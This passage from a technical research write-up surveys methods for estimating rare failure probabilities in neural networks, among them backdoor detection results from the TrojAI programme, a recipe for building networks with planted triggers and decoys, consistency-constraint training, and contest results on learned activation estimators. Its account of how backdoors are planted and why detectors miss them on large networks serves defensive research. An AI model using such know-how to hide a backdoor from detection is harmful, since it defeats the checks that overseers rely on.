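The larger and less encouraging body of evidence comes from TrojAI, a multi-year programme run by IARPA, the US intelligence community's research agency. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026) describes a series of rounds in which teams received labelled sets of clean and poisoned networks and submitted detectors to be tested on hidden ones. Some teams built detectors that used only the weights, as a learned rare-event estimator might. They computed statistics such as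 the mean, spread and singular values of each layer's weights and trained an ordinary classifier on them.

Over seven rounds, one such method had an AUROC between 0.72 and 0.99. It reached 0.99 on some small networks for detecting malicious software and for reinforcement learning, but only 0.75 on networks that locate objects in images. In the round where its AUROC was 0.72, it partly separated poisoned networks from clean ones, but its probabilities had a log loss of 0.97, worse than the 0.69 it would have scored by always answering 50%.

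The programme also tested generalisation by running detectors on networks from other rounds. The three rounds it compared all involved image classification, so they differed only modestly. Many detectors that did well in their own round still did badly on the others. One team's detectors did well on the third round's networks but poorly on those from the second and fourth. Another team improved with experience, and some of its fourth-round detectors also did well on the second round and reasonably on the third. Teams had to do substantial new work to move to a different field, such as from images to language.

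Reese and colleagues found that a weight-based detector became less accurate as networks grew, with the dataset and type of trigger held fixed. They think a larger network has more room to spread a backdoor over many small changes. But they also point out that larger networks yield more statistics, so the classifier needs more training examples to avoid overfitting. Methods that search for the trigger itself took much more computation and were arguably the most successful, especially on the larger models of later rounds. The report calls detection in today's large language models an unsolved problem.

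Small details of how a trigger was planted could also matter a great deal. In one study of poisoned language models, simple classifiers used the models' activations to detect whether a backdoor was active. Their AUROC averaged 0.998 when the attacker had trained the model to give the malicious response immediately after the trigger, but only 0.865 when the response could come anywhere later in the text. A synthetic set with only one planting method could therefore make the task look much easier than it is.

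These results suggest that variety in the training set helps with new triggers, that new architectures reduce accuracy somewhat, and that handling large networks is the least solved of the three problems. None of the experiments tested a mechanism as rare as 10⁻⁹. Most of the poisoned networks responded to their triggers nearly every time, and the detectors did not have to estimate how often the triggers would occur in ordinary inputs. No amount of variety would help with the cryptographic backdoors that no efficient estimator can detect.

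### Building and testing a synthetic set

A builder has to balance exact labels against realistic networks. If they plant a 30-bit trigger in an ordinary trained network, they know that the trigger contributes 9.3 × 10⁻¹⁰ to the failure probability, but not how much the network's other failures contribute. Ten million random runs without a failure only show that the other failures probably contribute less than 3 × 10⁻⁷, a bound more than 300 times the trigger's contribution.

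Networks that read few bits are the best compromise, because they can have learned structure and exact labels at once. A network with 24 input bits has about 17 million possible inputs, and a program can run it on all of them. Doing this for 10,000 trained networks takes about 170 billion runs, not much more than Wu and Hilton used to label their three language models. A full set could be built as follows:

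1. Train networks of several sizes and architectures on tasks with 20 to 24 input bits. Save them at different stages of training.
2. Give them a variety of failures: single triggers, several triggers at once, conditions that must hold together, and sums that rarely cross a threshold. Write some directly into the weights and train others in by poisoning. Leave many networks alone, so that the estimator also learns from failures that nobody planted.
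3. Add decoys, such as a trigger neuron with no path to the output. Otherwise the estimator can succeed by noticing that a trigger neuron exists.
4. Shuffle the neurons within each layer, and rescale them in ways that leave the network's function unchanged. Train some networks further on ordinary data after planting the failure.
5. Run every network on all its inputs after the last change to its weights, and store the outputs.
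6. Compute labels for many input distributions from the same stored outputs by changing the probability of each bit.

The last step yields many labels per network and forces the estimator to take the distribution into account. It also provides a check on larger networks, where enumeration is impossible. A 30-bit trigger has probability 9.3 × 10⁻¹⁰ when the bits are fair. If each bit takes its trigger value with probability 0.9, the trigger occurs on 4.2% of inputs, and a few thousand runs are enough to test whether it works as intended. They cannot rule out other rare failures, so the planted probability is only a lower bound on the network's failure probability.

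A random split into training and test networks would measure none of the three gaps, because both halves would have the same sizes, structures and mechanisms. Each gap needs its own test:

| Gap | Leave out of training | Test on |
|---|---|---|
| Size | All networks above a certain size | The larger networks |
| Structure | One architecture at a time | That architecture |
| Structure | All failures trained in by poisoning | Those failures |
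| Mechanisms | One type of failure at a time | That type |
| Mix of mechanisms | Nothing | A set where planted failures are 100 times less common |
| All three | Nothing | Ordinary trained networks, on events that sampling can label |

The builder should use control estimators and signed logarithmic errors here too, as when holding out whole mechanisms. Keeping one more set of networks unused until the end is also wise. TrojAI did this to check whether teams had tuned their detectors to the test set through repeated submissions, and found no sign of this in the cases it examined.

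The size test should use several network sizes, to show how quickly the estimator gets worse as networks grow. For example, an estimator trained on networks of up to 10,000 parameters might typically be wrong by a factor of two at 100,000 parameters and a factor of five at a million. Applying it to a model with ten billion parameters would still mean extrapolating over four more orders of magnitude, with no exact labels in that range.

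## Training on consistency constraints instead of labels

Exact labels are available only for small or specially built networks, but the rules of probability hold for networks of any size. If a language model ranks "cat" first on one prompt in a billion and "dog" first on two in a billion, it ranks one or the other first on three in a billion. Researchers can train an estimator to satisfy such relations without knowing any of the three probabilities, but estimates that satisfy them can still be wrong.

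### Five constraints and their losses

Additivity applies to events that cannot happen together, such as two tokens each ranking first. Averaging applies when the input distribution D divides into parts. If 30% of prompts are in Spanish and 70% in English, the overall probability is 0.3 times the probability for Spanish prompts plus 0.7 times the probability for English prompts. Monotonicity means an event can't be more likely than another event that includes it. The chain rule splits an event into stages, as multilevel splitting does, and the estimator treats "B given A" as a separate instance whose inputs all satisfy A. The step equation applies to systems that run over time, such as a car or a conversation. The chance of failure from the present state x equals the average chance from the next state.

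Write p for the true probability and f for the estimator's output.

| Constraint | Correct probabilities satisfy | Loss |
|---|---|---|
| Additivity | p(A or B) = p(A) + p(B) | [ln f(A or B) − ln(f(A) + f(B))]² |
| Averaging | p(D) = Σ wᵢ p(Dᵢ) | [ln f(D) − ln Σ wᵢ f(Dᵢ)]² |
| Monotonicity | p(A) ≤ p(B) if A implies B | [ln f(A) − ln f(B)]² if f(A) > f(B), otherwise 0 |
| Chain rule | p(A and B) = p(A) × p(B given A) | [ln f(A and B) − ln f(A) − ln f(B given A)]² |
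| Step equation | p(x) = E[p(next x)] | T/f(x) + ln f(x), with T = f(next x) |

The last loss is the training form of the Itakura–Saito loss, with T replacing the noisy label. T is the estimator's own output for one sampled next state, and the training program treats it as a constant.

The first four losses need no runs of the system. A program can generate millions of related events and distributions for one network, query the estimator on all of them and penalise every disagreement. But these four constraints hold for any probabilities, so they carry no information about the particular network. An estimator that was given one network and returned the correct probabilities for a different one would satisfy all four. The step equation does provide this information, because the system itself produces the next states.

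### A walk from 0 to 10

A small example shows how much that information can be worth. A walker moves along the positions 0 to 10, going up with probability 0.1 and down with probability 0.9, and stops on reaching either end. The rare event is that a walk starting at 1 reaches 10 before 0. Write f(i) for the chance of this from position i. The step equation is

f(i) = 0.1 × f(i+1) + 0.9 × f(i−1),

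and rearranging it gives

f(i+1) − f(i) = 9 × [f(i) − f(i−1)].

Each gap between neighbouring values is therefore nine times the gap below it. The boundary values are f(0) = 0 and f(10) = 1, so the first gap is f(1) itself, and the ten gaps add up to 1:

f(1) × (1 + 9 + 9² + … + 9⁹) = 1.

The sum in brackets is (9¹⁰ − 1)/8, which makes f(1) = 8/(9¹⁰ − 1), or about 2.3 × 10⁻⁹.

| Position | Chance of reaching 10 before 0 |
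|---|---|
| 1 | 2.3 × 10⁻⁹ |
| 3 | 2.1 × 10⁻⁷ |
| 5 | 1.7 × 10⁻⁵ |
| 7 | 1.4 × 10⁻³ |
| 9 | 0.11 |

A builder who doesn't know the step probabilities can estimate them from observed steps. With about 10,000 steps from each of the nine inner positions, or about 90,000 in total, solving the equations gives f(1) to within about 10%. None of these steps has to belong to a walk that climbs from 1 to 10. Plain sampling would need about 44 billion walks for the same accuracy. If the top were at 20, f(1) would fall to 6.6 × 10⁻¹⁹, but estimating it to within 10% would take only about 400,000 steps.

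This saves simulation only if the system can be started from any position. A builder who can only start walks at 1 would have to run about 48 million to see one reach position 9, and would need thousands of steps from that position.

### Consistent and wrong

Without the two boundary values, the step equation has useless solutions, such as setting every f(i) to 0.5 or every f(i) to zero. Fixing only f(0) = 0 rules out the first solution and gives the correct ratios (f(2) must be ten times f(1), for example), but the values can still have any scale, including zero. Fixing f(10) = 1 as well sets the scale.

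Wrong estimates can satisfy the other constraints too. An estimator that always outputs zero satisfies additivity and averaging, because sums and averages of zeros are zero. Logarithmic losses are undefined at zero, but an estimator can output values arbitrarily close to it. Multiplying every estimate by 1,000 preserves additivity, averaging and monotonicity as long as no scaled estimate exceeds 1. The chain rule also still holds if the conditional probabilities are left unscaled.

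Requiring the estimated probabilities of an event and its complement to add up to 1 prevents both from being zero, but it hardly restricts the estimate for the rare event. An estimate of 10⁻⁹ satisfies the constraint if the complement gets 0.999999999, as does 10⁻⁶ with 0.999999.

An anchor can come from a boundary, an event common enough to measure, or a network small enough to solve exactly. It is useful only if a series of constraints connects it to the target probability. No law of probability connects the failure rates of two different networks, so an anchor for a small network fixes the scale for a large one only if the estimator happens to generalise from one to the other.

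It is safer to build an anchor at zero into the estimator than to enforce it with a penalty. One way is to multiply the estimator's output by a factor that vanishes at the boundary. If training leaves f(0) at 10⁻⁶ instead of 0, the step equation carries the error up to f(1), which comes out at about 10⁻⁶, more than 400 times too high. A squared-error penalty at the boundary would be only 10⁻¹², too small to affect training noticeably.

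### Why residuals must be relative

The residual of a constraint is the difference between its two sides. Suppose the builder computes the averages in the step equation exactly, squares the residuals and adds them up over positions 1 to 9. If only f(1) is wrong, and it is a thousand times too high, the total is about 10⁻¹¹. If only f(9) is wrong, and it is 1% too high, the total is about 1.2 × 10⁻⁶. The harmless error at position 9 therefore adds about 130,000 times as much to the total as the disastrous one at position 1, so training will mainly reduce the harmless error. Dividing each residual by the size of the probability removes this imbalance, which is why the losses in the first table depend on ratios.

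Sampling the next state causes another problem. The expected squared difference between f(x) and f(next x) is the squared residual plus the variance of f(next x). Unlike the variance of ordinary labels, this variance depends on the estimator, so training can reduce the loss by making f flatter. If the builder samples the nine inner positions equally often and minimises the squared difference over all the values of f at once, f(1) comes out at 0.058, about 25 million times too high, even with unlimited data and correct boundary values.

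This is called the *double-sampling problem* because one solution is to draw two independent next states and multiply their residuals. Another is to hold the next state's value constant during each update, as in the loss T/f + ln f. Squared differences between logarithms don't work with a single sampled next state. At position 5, with correct values at positions 4 and 6, they would give an answer too low by a factor of 5.8, because of the same bias that occurs with skewed labels. The squared logarithms in the first table are safe only when the program computes the whole sum. When an average has too many parts to compute, the builder can sample one part at a time and use the step equation's loss.

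### Temporal difference learning

In reinforcement learning, methods that fit the step equation are called *temporal difference learning*. Cheng and Weare (2024) proved in *The surprising efficiency of temporal difference learning for rare event prediction* that the advantage seen in the walk holds much more widely. They give the chance that a self-driving car crashes as one example of a suitable problem.

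They study systems with n possible states and the least-squares version of the method. This version counts how often each state led to each other state in short recorded stretches, puts those frequencies into the step equation and solves for all the values together. The theorem has three conditions:

- Every state supplies at least a fixed fraction of 1/n of the starting points.
- Steps that each have at least some fixed probability connect every inner state to every other state.
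- The probability of a jump falls off very quickly with its length.

Under these conditions, the amount of data needed for a given relative accuracy grows no faster than n³, even if the event's probability shrinks exponentially with n. In that case, the amount of data needed for plain sampling grows exponentially.

Cheng and Weare show that small errors from counting transitions don't ruin the solution, even when escape from the inner states takes very long. This is surprising because the equations are then so sensitive that, by the usual analysis of linear equations, small errors in the measured frequencies could ruin it. The solution stays accurate because counting errors are smaller for rarer transitions, and because the many indirect routes between two states matter more than the rare direct jump.

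Their experiments used chains of 20, 40 and 80 states with three stable regions, where the system stays for exponentially long times. They estimated both the average time to reach an end and the chance of reaching one end before the other. With 10n³ observed steps for a chain of n states, or about five million for the longest chain, the relative squared error grew more slowly than n³. On a version of the 40-state chain that moved less often, observed stretches of about 30 steps gave the smallest error. Very long stretches reduce the method to plain sampling.

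The method failed when Cheng and Weare drew the starting points in proportion to how often the system visits each state over a long run, as happens when one long recording is cut into pieces. The error then grew exponentially with n, and at 80 states the equations usually did not determine an answer. The step equation removes the need to observe the whole rare event, but training still requires data from the unlikely states along the way.

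The theorem covers systems with finitely many states and a separate value for each. Cheng and Weare leave neural networks and continuous states to future work. They warn that the common online form of temporal difference learning, which updates the estimates a little after each observation, converges very slowly when the event takes a long time to occur.

### Committors in molecular simulation

Chemists have trained neural networks on the step equation for years. A molecule in a simulation may stay in one stable shape, A, for a very long time before changing to another, B. The *committor* of a configuration is the chance that a molecule starting there reaches B before A, so the values in the walk are the committor of a very simple system. A network that estimates the committor is an input-level predictor.

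*Approximating committor functions* (Pigeon, Stoltz and Lelièvre, 2026) reviews the training methods. One runs many simulations from each configuration and uses the fraction that reach B as a label, which takes as much computation as plain sampling. Most alternatives replace these labels with constraints. Some penalise the residual of the committor's differential equation, which is the step equation for infinitely short steps. Others use the step equation over a longer time interval.

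Trivial solutions appear here too. The boundary values are 0 in A and 1 in B, and the programmer can either build them into the network or add a penalty for missing them. Even when they are built in, the estimate has to change smoothly from the boundary value to the network's own output in a narrow zone around A and B. Pigeon and colleagues point out that a constant output solves the problem if the training data contain too few configurations from that zone.

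Another method avoids double sampling by using a special property of molecular simulations at equilibrium. When every transition happens as often as its reverse, the true committor minimises the expected squared difference between its values at successive states. The same loss failed in the walk because the positions were sampled equally often. It would give exactly 8/(9¹⁰ − 1) if the walker could also leave the two ends again and the data contained each position in its natural proportion, nine times rarer than the one below. But position 9 would then supply only about two observations in a billion.

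*An exact multiple-time-step variational formulation for the committor and the transition rate* (Lorpaiboon, Weare and Dinner, 2025) corrects a flaw in how people apply this loss. The loss is exact only for single time steps, but practical work uses longer intervals, partly because researchers usually track only some of a molecule's variables, and over short intervals those variables alone don't determine what is likely to happen next. Over a long interval, the molecule may enter A or B and leave again, and comparing only the two end points misses this. The corrected loss uses the boundary value from the moment the molecule first enters A or B. In tests on three molecular systems, the new estimates depended much less on the length of the interval.

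Training was still difficult. Lorpaiboon and colleagues used small networks with two layers of 100 neurons, and the loss repeatedly spiked and recovered without settling. They needed large batches and a low learning rate to control this. Overfitting was a major problem, and standard remedies such as dropout and weight decay made the results worse. They also preferred to enforce boundary values with penalties because building the values in, in their experience, often produced unphysical jumps near A and B. But penalties can leave small errors at the boundaries, and in a rare-event estimator, even a small error where the value should be zero can do damage.

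The main practical problem is getting data from between the stable states. Ordinary simulations cluster around A and B, as *Estimating Committor Functions via Deep Adaptive Sampling on Rare Transition Paths* (2025) notes, while the committor changes mostly in the region between them. The review *Enhanced Sampling in the Age of Machine Learning* (2025) also describes informative data as inherently rare. The usual solution is a loop in which a rough committor steers new simulations towards the transition region, and the new data improve the committor. *Ceci n'est pas un committor, yet it samples like one* (2026) tries to reduce the computation such a loop requires by making the network less demanding to train. Pigeon and colleagues pair training with a form of multilevel splitting that uses the current committor as its score. Their loop requires only knowledge of A and B at the start, though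 they tested it on two-dimensional problems and not on real molecules.

### Chemical reactions and the states nobody sampled

The step equation works backwards from outcomes to starting states, but a program can also work forwards, following the whole probability distribution as it changes. *Tracking large chemical reaction networks and rare events by neural networks* (Weng, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) does this for mixtures of reacting molecules, where a state is a list of how many molecules of each kind are present. At each moment, a neural network represents the probability of every possible list. The loss measures how far the network's distribution for the next moment is from the one obtained by applying the known reaction rates to the current distribution.

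This setup largely avoids the scaling problem. The starting distribution is known, and the network's design forces its probabilities to sum to 1, so the network cannot output zero everywhere or multiply all its answers by a constant. It can still get the rare states wrong, because a small error in the probabilities of common states can offset errors in the rare ones and keep the total at 1.

Sampling makes such errors likely because the training program draws states from the network's own current distribution, so it seldom visits states to which the network gives little probability. Weng and colleagues explain that these states receive little learning signal and the estimates for them become biased. They offer three remedies: adding some states chosen uniformly at random, spreading each distribution over neighbouring molecule counts, and flattening the distribution by raising its probabilities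 to a power below 1.

Training on the Schlögl model, a reaction system that rarely switches between its two stable conditions, required this extra sampling. In the versions with eight linked sites, which have up to 3 × 10¹⁵ possible states, uniformly chosen states made up 15% of each training batch. This brought the results markedly closer to those of direct simulation. Training took 79 hours on one graphics card with the sites in a line and 103 hours with the sites in a grid. Too much exploration takes samples away from the common states and can bias the results there.

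The remedy suits systems whose rare states make up a sizable fraction of all possible states. It would not help in the two-token trigger example above, because the prompts in that example are already uniformly random.

### Estimates that should not predict their own errors

The theory is much less settled for estimates about neural networks. In *Towards a Law of Iterated Expectations for Heuristic Estimators*, Christiano, Hilton and colleagues (2024) ask what consistency conditions a procedure should meet if it takes a mathematical expression and some arguments about it and returns a best guess of the expression's value. The probability of a catastrophe is one such expression, and the arguments would describe how the network works.

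Christiano and colleagues' main candidate is a constraint between earlier and later estimates. Their example is the sum of the sixth decimal digits of the square roots of 101 to 120. With no further information, each digit is 4.5 on average, so the best guess for the sum is 90. A proof that the first digit is 5 raises the guess to 90.5, and proofs for all 20 digits bring it to 78, the exact sum. Before it has any proofs, the procedure should estimate that its later guess will be 90 on average. If it estimated 91, its current guess should already be 91. They call this property iterated estimation, after the law of iterated expectations in probability theory. The step equation also follows from that law.

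However, a procedure can satisfy iterated estimation no matter how bad its estimates are. When asked to guess its own later estimate, it can recognise the form of the question and repeat its current estimate, which makes the answers consistent by construction.

Christiano and colleagues therefore tried an objective version, which requires the errors to average zero over a stated distribution of problems and to be uncorrelated with simple predictors. This version had problems in cases that looked easy. In one, computing the correct linear combination of two simple estimates was #P-hard. In another, the combination was easy to compute but sometimes gave negative estimates for quantities that could not be negative. The choice of distribution also seemed arbitrary. They concluded that this version was not an adequate substitute.

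Christiano and colleagues also consider two older requirements. Linearity includes additivity, which means that the estimate of a sum equals the sum of the estimates. Respect for proofs means that an estimate never falls below a proven lower bound. For logic circuits, a known algorithm satisfies both by solving a large set of linear constraints, but arguments that contain no useful information can change its answers. They judge the two requirements too weak to single out a sensible estimator, and had not found a third that would. An estimator trained on such constraints alone could therefore reach zero loss and still be unreasonable.

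### Whether consistent forecasters are accurate

In *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters*, Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues (2024) tested directly whether consistency goes with accuracy when language models forecast world events. They asked forecasters built on eight language models, including GPT-4o and o1-preview, for the probabilities of logically related events. They scored inconsistency by arbitrage, the profit a trader could guarantee by betting against the contradictory forecasts. Then they compared this score with the Brier score, the average squared error of the forecasts once the outcomes were known.

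Four of their ten checks correspond closely to constraints in the first table. A correlation of 1 would mean that inconsistency tracked inaccuracy perfectly.

| Constraint | Correlation on prediction-market questions | Correlation on questions from news articles |
|---|---|---|
| Additivity | 0.20 | 0.02 |
| Averaging | 0.20 | −0.11 |
| Monotonicity | 0.51 | 0.21 |
| Chain rule | 0.92 | 0.71 |
| All ten checks together | 0.62 | 0.49 |

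The chain rule was clearly the most informative constraint, and additivity and averaging provided little information. Individual figures are unreliable, though. With a different measure of inconsistency, the correlation for averaging on the prediction-market questions was 0.77. Paleka and colleagues tested only a limited set of forecasters and acknowledge that part of the correlation arises because better models are both more consistent and more accurate.

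The team also tested whether making a forecaster more consistent makes it more accurate, which matters more for training. They asked GPT-4o mini several related questions and adjusted its answers to remove the contradictions. The adjusted forecasts were more consistent on the checks used for the adjustment, but not reliably so on other checks, and they were not reliably more accurate. The team did not retrain the model, so a training run might do better, but Paleka and colleagues warn that a model could learn to satisfy the checks without improving its forecasts. For example, a model that answers 50% to every question passes seven of the ten checks.

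Their arbitrage score would also need changing for rare events. It is more sensitive near 0 and 1 than a plain difference between probabilities, but not sensitive enough. Suppose a forecaster gives an event a probability of 10⁻⁶ and its complement a probability of 1 − 10⁻⁹, which implies a probability of 10⁻⁹ for the event. The two answers disagree by a factor of 1,000, yet the score, which is the guaranteed profit from arbitrage, is about 9 × 10⁻⁷. This is far below the threshold for failing a check, which was 0.01, the score for assigning 50% to an event and 60% to its complement.

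### When a network has no usable steps

A language model produces its answer in steps, one token at a time. The chance that an unfinished answer ends in harm is therefore the average of the chances after each possible next token, weighted by the model's probabilities for those tokens. Finished answers provide the boundary values, since the catastrophe detector marks each one as 1 or 0. If a program also draws the prompt token by token, the value for the empty text is the probability of catastrophe for the whole instance. A builder can start from unlikely text, such as an answer that has already begun to comply, just as Cheng and Weare started their chains in every state.

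Intermediate steps do not always reduce the number of observations needed, however. The walk was easy because it had only nine inner states, so each could be observed thousands of times. With the two-token trigger, there are 50,000 possible states after the first token, and only one can lead to the trigger. A builder who estimates a separate value for each first token needs about 250,000 observations from each to expect five positives from the right one. That makes 12.5 billion observations in total, as many as plain sampling needs for five positives. A neural network could do better only by using other evidence, such as the weights, to identify which first token leads towards the trigger. The step equation does not provide that evidence.

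Consistency constraints are even less useful within a single pass through a network. The input determines every later layer, so the probability of failure at each layer is already 0 or 1. A step equation from layer to layer would only copy the final answer back to the input, without averaging over anything.

The distribution of activations over all inputs can change gradually from layer to layer. Christiano and colleagues suggest training a model of that distribution at each layer, with a loss that includes the disagreement between the models at neighbouring layers. This resembles what Weng and colleagues do from one moment to the next, and it would have the same difficulty with rare states. If a neuron is active on one input in 2.5 billion, a model that treats it as always inactive barely disagrees with the correct distribution. Giving disagreements about rarer states more weight would make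 the error matter, but only once the program had found an input or a pattern in the network's weights that revealed it.

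## How learned estimators did when labels were plentiful

The ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge, a contest held from May to October 2026, tested whether one neural network can learn to predict another's behaviour from its weights, and whether doing so beats running the other network. Both questions would remain open even if every training network had an accurate label. The contest tested them on a quantity that is easy to label.

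### The task and its labels

The Alignment Research Center ran the contest with AIcrowd, a company that hosts machine-learning competitions. Each entry was a program that received the weights of a random ReLU network and had to predict the average activation of every neuron in the last layer over normally distributed inputs. Contestants could use any method, including running the network. In Phase 1, the first scored round, the networks had 32 layers of 256 neurons.

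AIcrowd's *Problem Setup* gives the score, where lower is better, as

mean squared error × max(0.1, computation used / budget).

The Phase 1 budget was enough to run a network on about 65,000 inputs. The score was the squared error times a multiplier that grew in proportion to the budget used, but using less than a tenth of the budget did not lower the multiplier further. Above a tenth, plain sampling gets about the same score however many runs it uses, because doubling the runs halves the squared error and doubles the multiplier. *A Technique Census of Phase 1*, a contestant's survey of the published entries, reports that this score was 6.47 × 10⁻⁷ in the grader's own comparison (jamesrahenry, 2026).

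To make the labels, AIcrowd ran each test network on a billion random inputs and averaged the activations. AIcrowd's *How Ground Truth Is Generated* puts the labels' squared error at about 2 × 10⁻¹⁰, far below the error of any entry described here.

A billion runs are plenty for estimating a mean because every run provides information about it. If a neuron's activation varies by about as much as its average, 100 runs give the average to within about 10%, and a billion runs give it to within about 0.003%. But a billion runs would include an event of probability 10⁻⁹ only about once. The contest's results are therefore evidence about whether learning from weights works once labels exist, but they don't make rare events easier to label.

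### Replacing the hand-designed method

Among the contestants, Keenan Pepper came closest to training a pure learned estimator. *Sampling-Free Estimation of Deep ReLU Activations* (Pepper, 2026) describes a metanetwork trained to predict a network's mean activations directly from its weights. The best version had 49 million parameters and learned from 15,000 labelled networks. Its squared error was 9.3 × 10⁻⁴, about 55 times that of the partly hand-designed method Pepper eventually submitted. Plain sampling reaches the same error with about 45 runs.

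More data helped, but Pepper's projection for a million training networks was still about 2 × 10⁻⁴. That projection is based on a small scan of model and data sizes, so a much larger effort might do better than projected. Pepper estimates that the hand-designed mathematics helps as much on this task as having 100 to 1,000 times as much training data.

Another contestant, trim_qewas (2026), tried replacing only part of the calculation. *The Compendium* reports results for seven kinds of small "student" model, most of them trained to predict a network's final output from its activations at layer 16. These are closer to input-level predictors than to learned estimators, because each prediction is for one input. The simplest serious candidate, a linear model fitted by least squares, had a squared bias of about 10⁻⁷. A larger nonlinear student did 200 times worse.

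The linear model had an advantage because least squares forces its errors to average zero over the training inputs, and the goal of the contest is to estimate an average. A neural network trained by gradient descent can predict individual outputs closely and still be slightly too high or too low on average. But even the linear model didn't save computation, because it needed the average activation at layer 16, which took about as much work to find as the answer itself. With equal computation, its error was 1.07 to 2.41 times that of plain sampling.

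The same contestant also trained a hypernetwork, here a model that takes a network as input and predicts the error of a low-compute, hand-designed estimate. Applying the predicted correction slightly raised the squared error on the test networks, from 0.564 to 0.588. The predicted and true corrections were essentially uncorrelated (0.0012).

trim_qewas concludes that no cheap description of a network contains the answer. The experiment is too small to show that, as it had 48 training networks and 12 test networks. The hand-designed estimate was also so crude that it gave nearly the same number for every network, which left the hypernetwork with almost the whole problem to solve. None of these models went into the submitted entry, which blended a hand-designed calculation with sampling and scored 1.86 × 10⁻⁷.

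### Learning inside a hand-designed method

Pepper's submission started from cumulant propagation. It tracks the means, the second moments and part of the third cumulant, along with 32 extra numbers per neuron that it learns how to use. Small components, with 392,000 parameters in all, adjust these quantities at each layer. Pepper trained the components together by comparing the final means with their labels and passing the error back through all 32 layers.

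Neither the number nor the quality of the labels limited this design. The training set held 499,000 networks, but the run was set to take 24,000 steps of eight networks each, so it could use at most 192,000 of them. The best version appeared at step 2,999, after about 24,000 networks, and further training did not improve the error on held-out networks. Pepper's *Bitter-lesson-pilled sampling-free propagator yielding 1.5e-5 raw MSE*, posted under the forum name keenanpepper, reports label noise of about 1.2 × 10⁻⁸, less than a thousandth of the estimator's final error.

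The entry's squared error was 1.50 × 10⁻⁵, compared with 5.9 × 10⁻⁵ for a similar calculation with no learned parts. A sampler with evenly spread inputs did better, reaching 3.8 × 10⁻⁶ with the same amount of arithmetic as the entry, equivalent to 6,130 runs of the network.

Pepper then switched off the learned components one at a time. The largest was an attention model meant to correct the relationships between pairs of neurons, and the whole architecture was built around it. Removing it changed the squared error by only 0.02%, although it accounted for 61% of the entry's computation. Training had driven its output almost to zero. Deleting it would have improved the score from 1.95 × 10⁻⁶ to about 1.50 × 10⁻⁶.

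Most of the benefit came from much smaller parts. Removing a simple correction to the second moments, which used 2.3% of the compute, made the error 3.5 times larger. The correction did not make the second moments more accurate, and in a related version it moved them further from their true values, which offset errors elsewhere. Substituting the true second moments in that version made the final answer worse. Anyone who improves one part of such an estimator therefore has to retrain the rest, and can't treat the corrected intermediate values as estimates of the true ones.

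An even simpler correction did nearly as well. *Characterizing a systematic scale bias in Gaussian-closure activation estimation* (pscamillo, 2026) corrected the version of cumulant propagation that tracks only means and covariances. That method's final estimates were too high by a nearly constant proportion, and multiplying them all by 0.992 cut the squared error from 8.4 × 10⁻⁵ to 2.6 × 10⁻⁵. When pscamillo fitted the factor on 80 networks and applied it to 20 others, the error on those 20 also fell about threefold.

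Nobody had derived the factor from theory, but the bias it corrects builds up with depth, since the best factor is exactly 1 at the first layer and falls gradually to 0.992. On 12 networks, the corrected estimates had a lower average error than the Alignment Research Center's program for tracking third cumulants, which took about 500 times as much computation. But the entry scored 2.45 × 10⁻⁶, almost four times worse than plain sampling.

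### Correcting a sampler

The learned entries that beat plain sampling all used sampling for the main estimate. They used hand-designed calculations, with a learned adjustment, to remove some of that estimate's noise.

Liston, in *Bias–Variance Tradeoff Across Control Layers*, explains one such design:

1. Run the network on 6,000 to 8,600 random inputs and average the activations at every layer.
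2. Calculate the mean activations at layer 22 from the weights, using cumulant propagation.
3. Subtract the calculated means from the sampled ones. If the calculation were exact, the difference would show how unrepresentative this particular sample was.
4. Work out how that difference would carry through the last ten layers, and subtract 60% of it from the sampled means at the end.

The calculation at layer 22 is not exact, and its errors enter the final answer in step 4, so Liston trained a recurrent network with 51,842 parameters to predict them. This predictor moves through the layers in order, using statistics from the calculation and the sample, and passes its earlier corrections forward through the network's weights. The labels came from 320,000 runs on each training network. Early training used 15,000 networks, and later stages used 3,200 of those.

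Liston tested the learned correction on 20 networks with a simplified version of the entry, comparing the best of a few settings with and without it. The correction lowered the squared error by 17.2% with 30,000 samples and by 19.1% with 60,000. In the contest, the upgrade that introduced the layer-22 method and its learned correction lowered the squared error by 22.5%, but it also used more computation, so the score improved by only 1.3%.

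A design flaw limited the gain. Some of the recurrent network's inputs came from the same sample whose noise the method was trying to remove, so its correction partly copied that noise. Averaging the correction over eight separate samples would have lowered the error by a further 22.6%, but would have exceeded an actual entry's budget. Methods that combine a learned correction with sampling should keep the two from sharing noise.

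Team Puffi, in *The ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge*, describes a similar entry that makes its comparison at layer 9. It uses 66,048 fixed directions, chosen to cover the input space evenly, instead of random inputs. The calculation for the first nine layers contains 90 coefficients, ten per layer, which the team fitted on labelled networks and then froze. For each new network, the program also fits how a discrepancy at layer 9 affects the last layer.

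Across 50 networks, the whole correction lowered the squared error by 17.6%, with a 95% interval from 7.8% to 26.3%. The 90 coefficients contributed less than this, because the comparison also removed the hand-designed part of the correction. The team had also used these networks before.

A rival entry gives a rough check. According to jamesrahenry, the contestant kaileh57 used the same number of evenly spread directions without this correction and scored 9.69 × 10⁻⁸, while Team Puffi scored 9.09 × 10⁻⁸. The scores differed by only about 6%, though the entries also differed in other ways.

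### Scores against plain sampling

*Phase 1 Write-Ups, Team Puffi* also describes an entry that uses no sampling and adds some fitted coefficients to cumulant propagation. *Kerdock/MUB Spherical Cubature for White-Box Activation Estimation* (skye_nygaard, 2026) describes an entry that uses evenly spread directions and fast arithmetic, with nothing learned.

| Entry | Main estimate | Learned part | Score | Compared with plain sampling |
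|---|---|---|---|---|
| pscamillo | Calculation | One factor | 2.45 × 10⁻⁶ | 3.8 times worse |
| Pepper | Calculation | 392,000 parameters | 1.95 × 10⁻⁶ | 3.0 times worse |
| Team Puffi, first entry | Calculation | A few coefficients | 1.65 × 10⁻⁶ | 2.6 times worse |
| Plain sampling | Sampling | None | 6.47 × 10⁻⁷ | – |
| skye_nygaard | Sampling | None | 1.55 × 10⁻⁷ | 4.2 times better |
| Liston | Sampling | 51,842 parameters | 1.33 × 10⁻⁷ | 4.9 times better |
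| kaileh57 | Sampling | None | 9.69 × 10⁻⁸ | 6.7 times better |
| Team Puffi, second entry | Sampling | 90 coefficients, plus a fit to each network | 9.09 × 10⁻⁸ | 7.1 times better |

An entry's success against plain sampling depended on whether its main estimate came from sampling, and the amount of learning made little difference. The two sampling entries without learning finished close to the two with learned corrections. Most of Liston's improvement also came from better-chosen inputs and arithmetic that took less compute.

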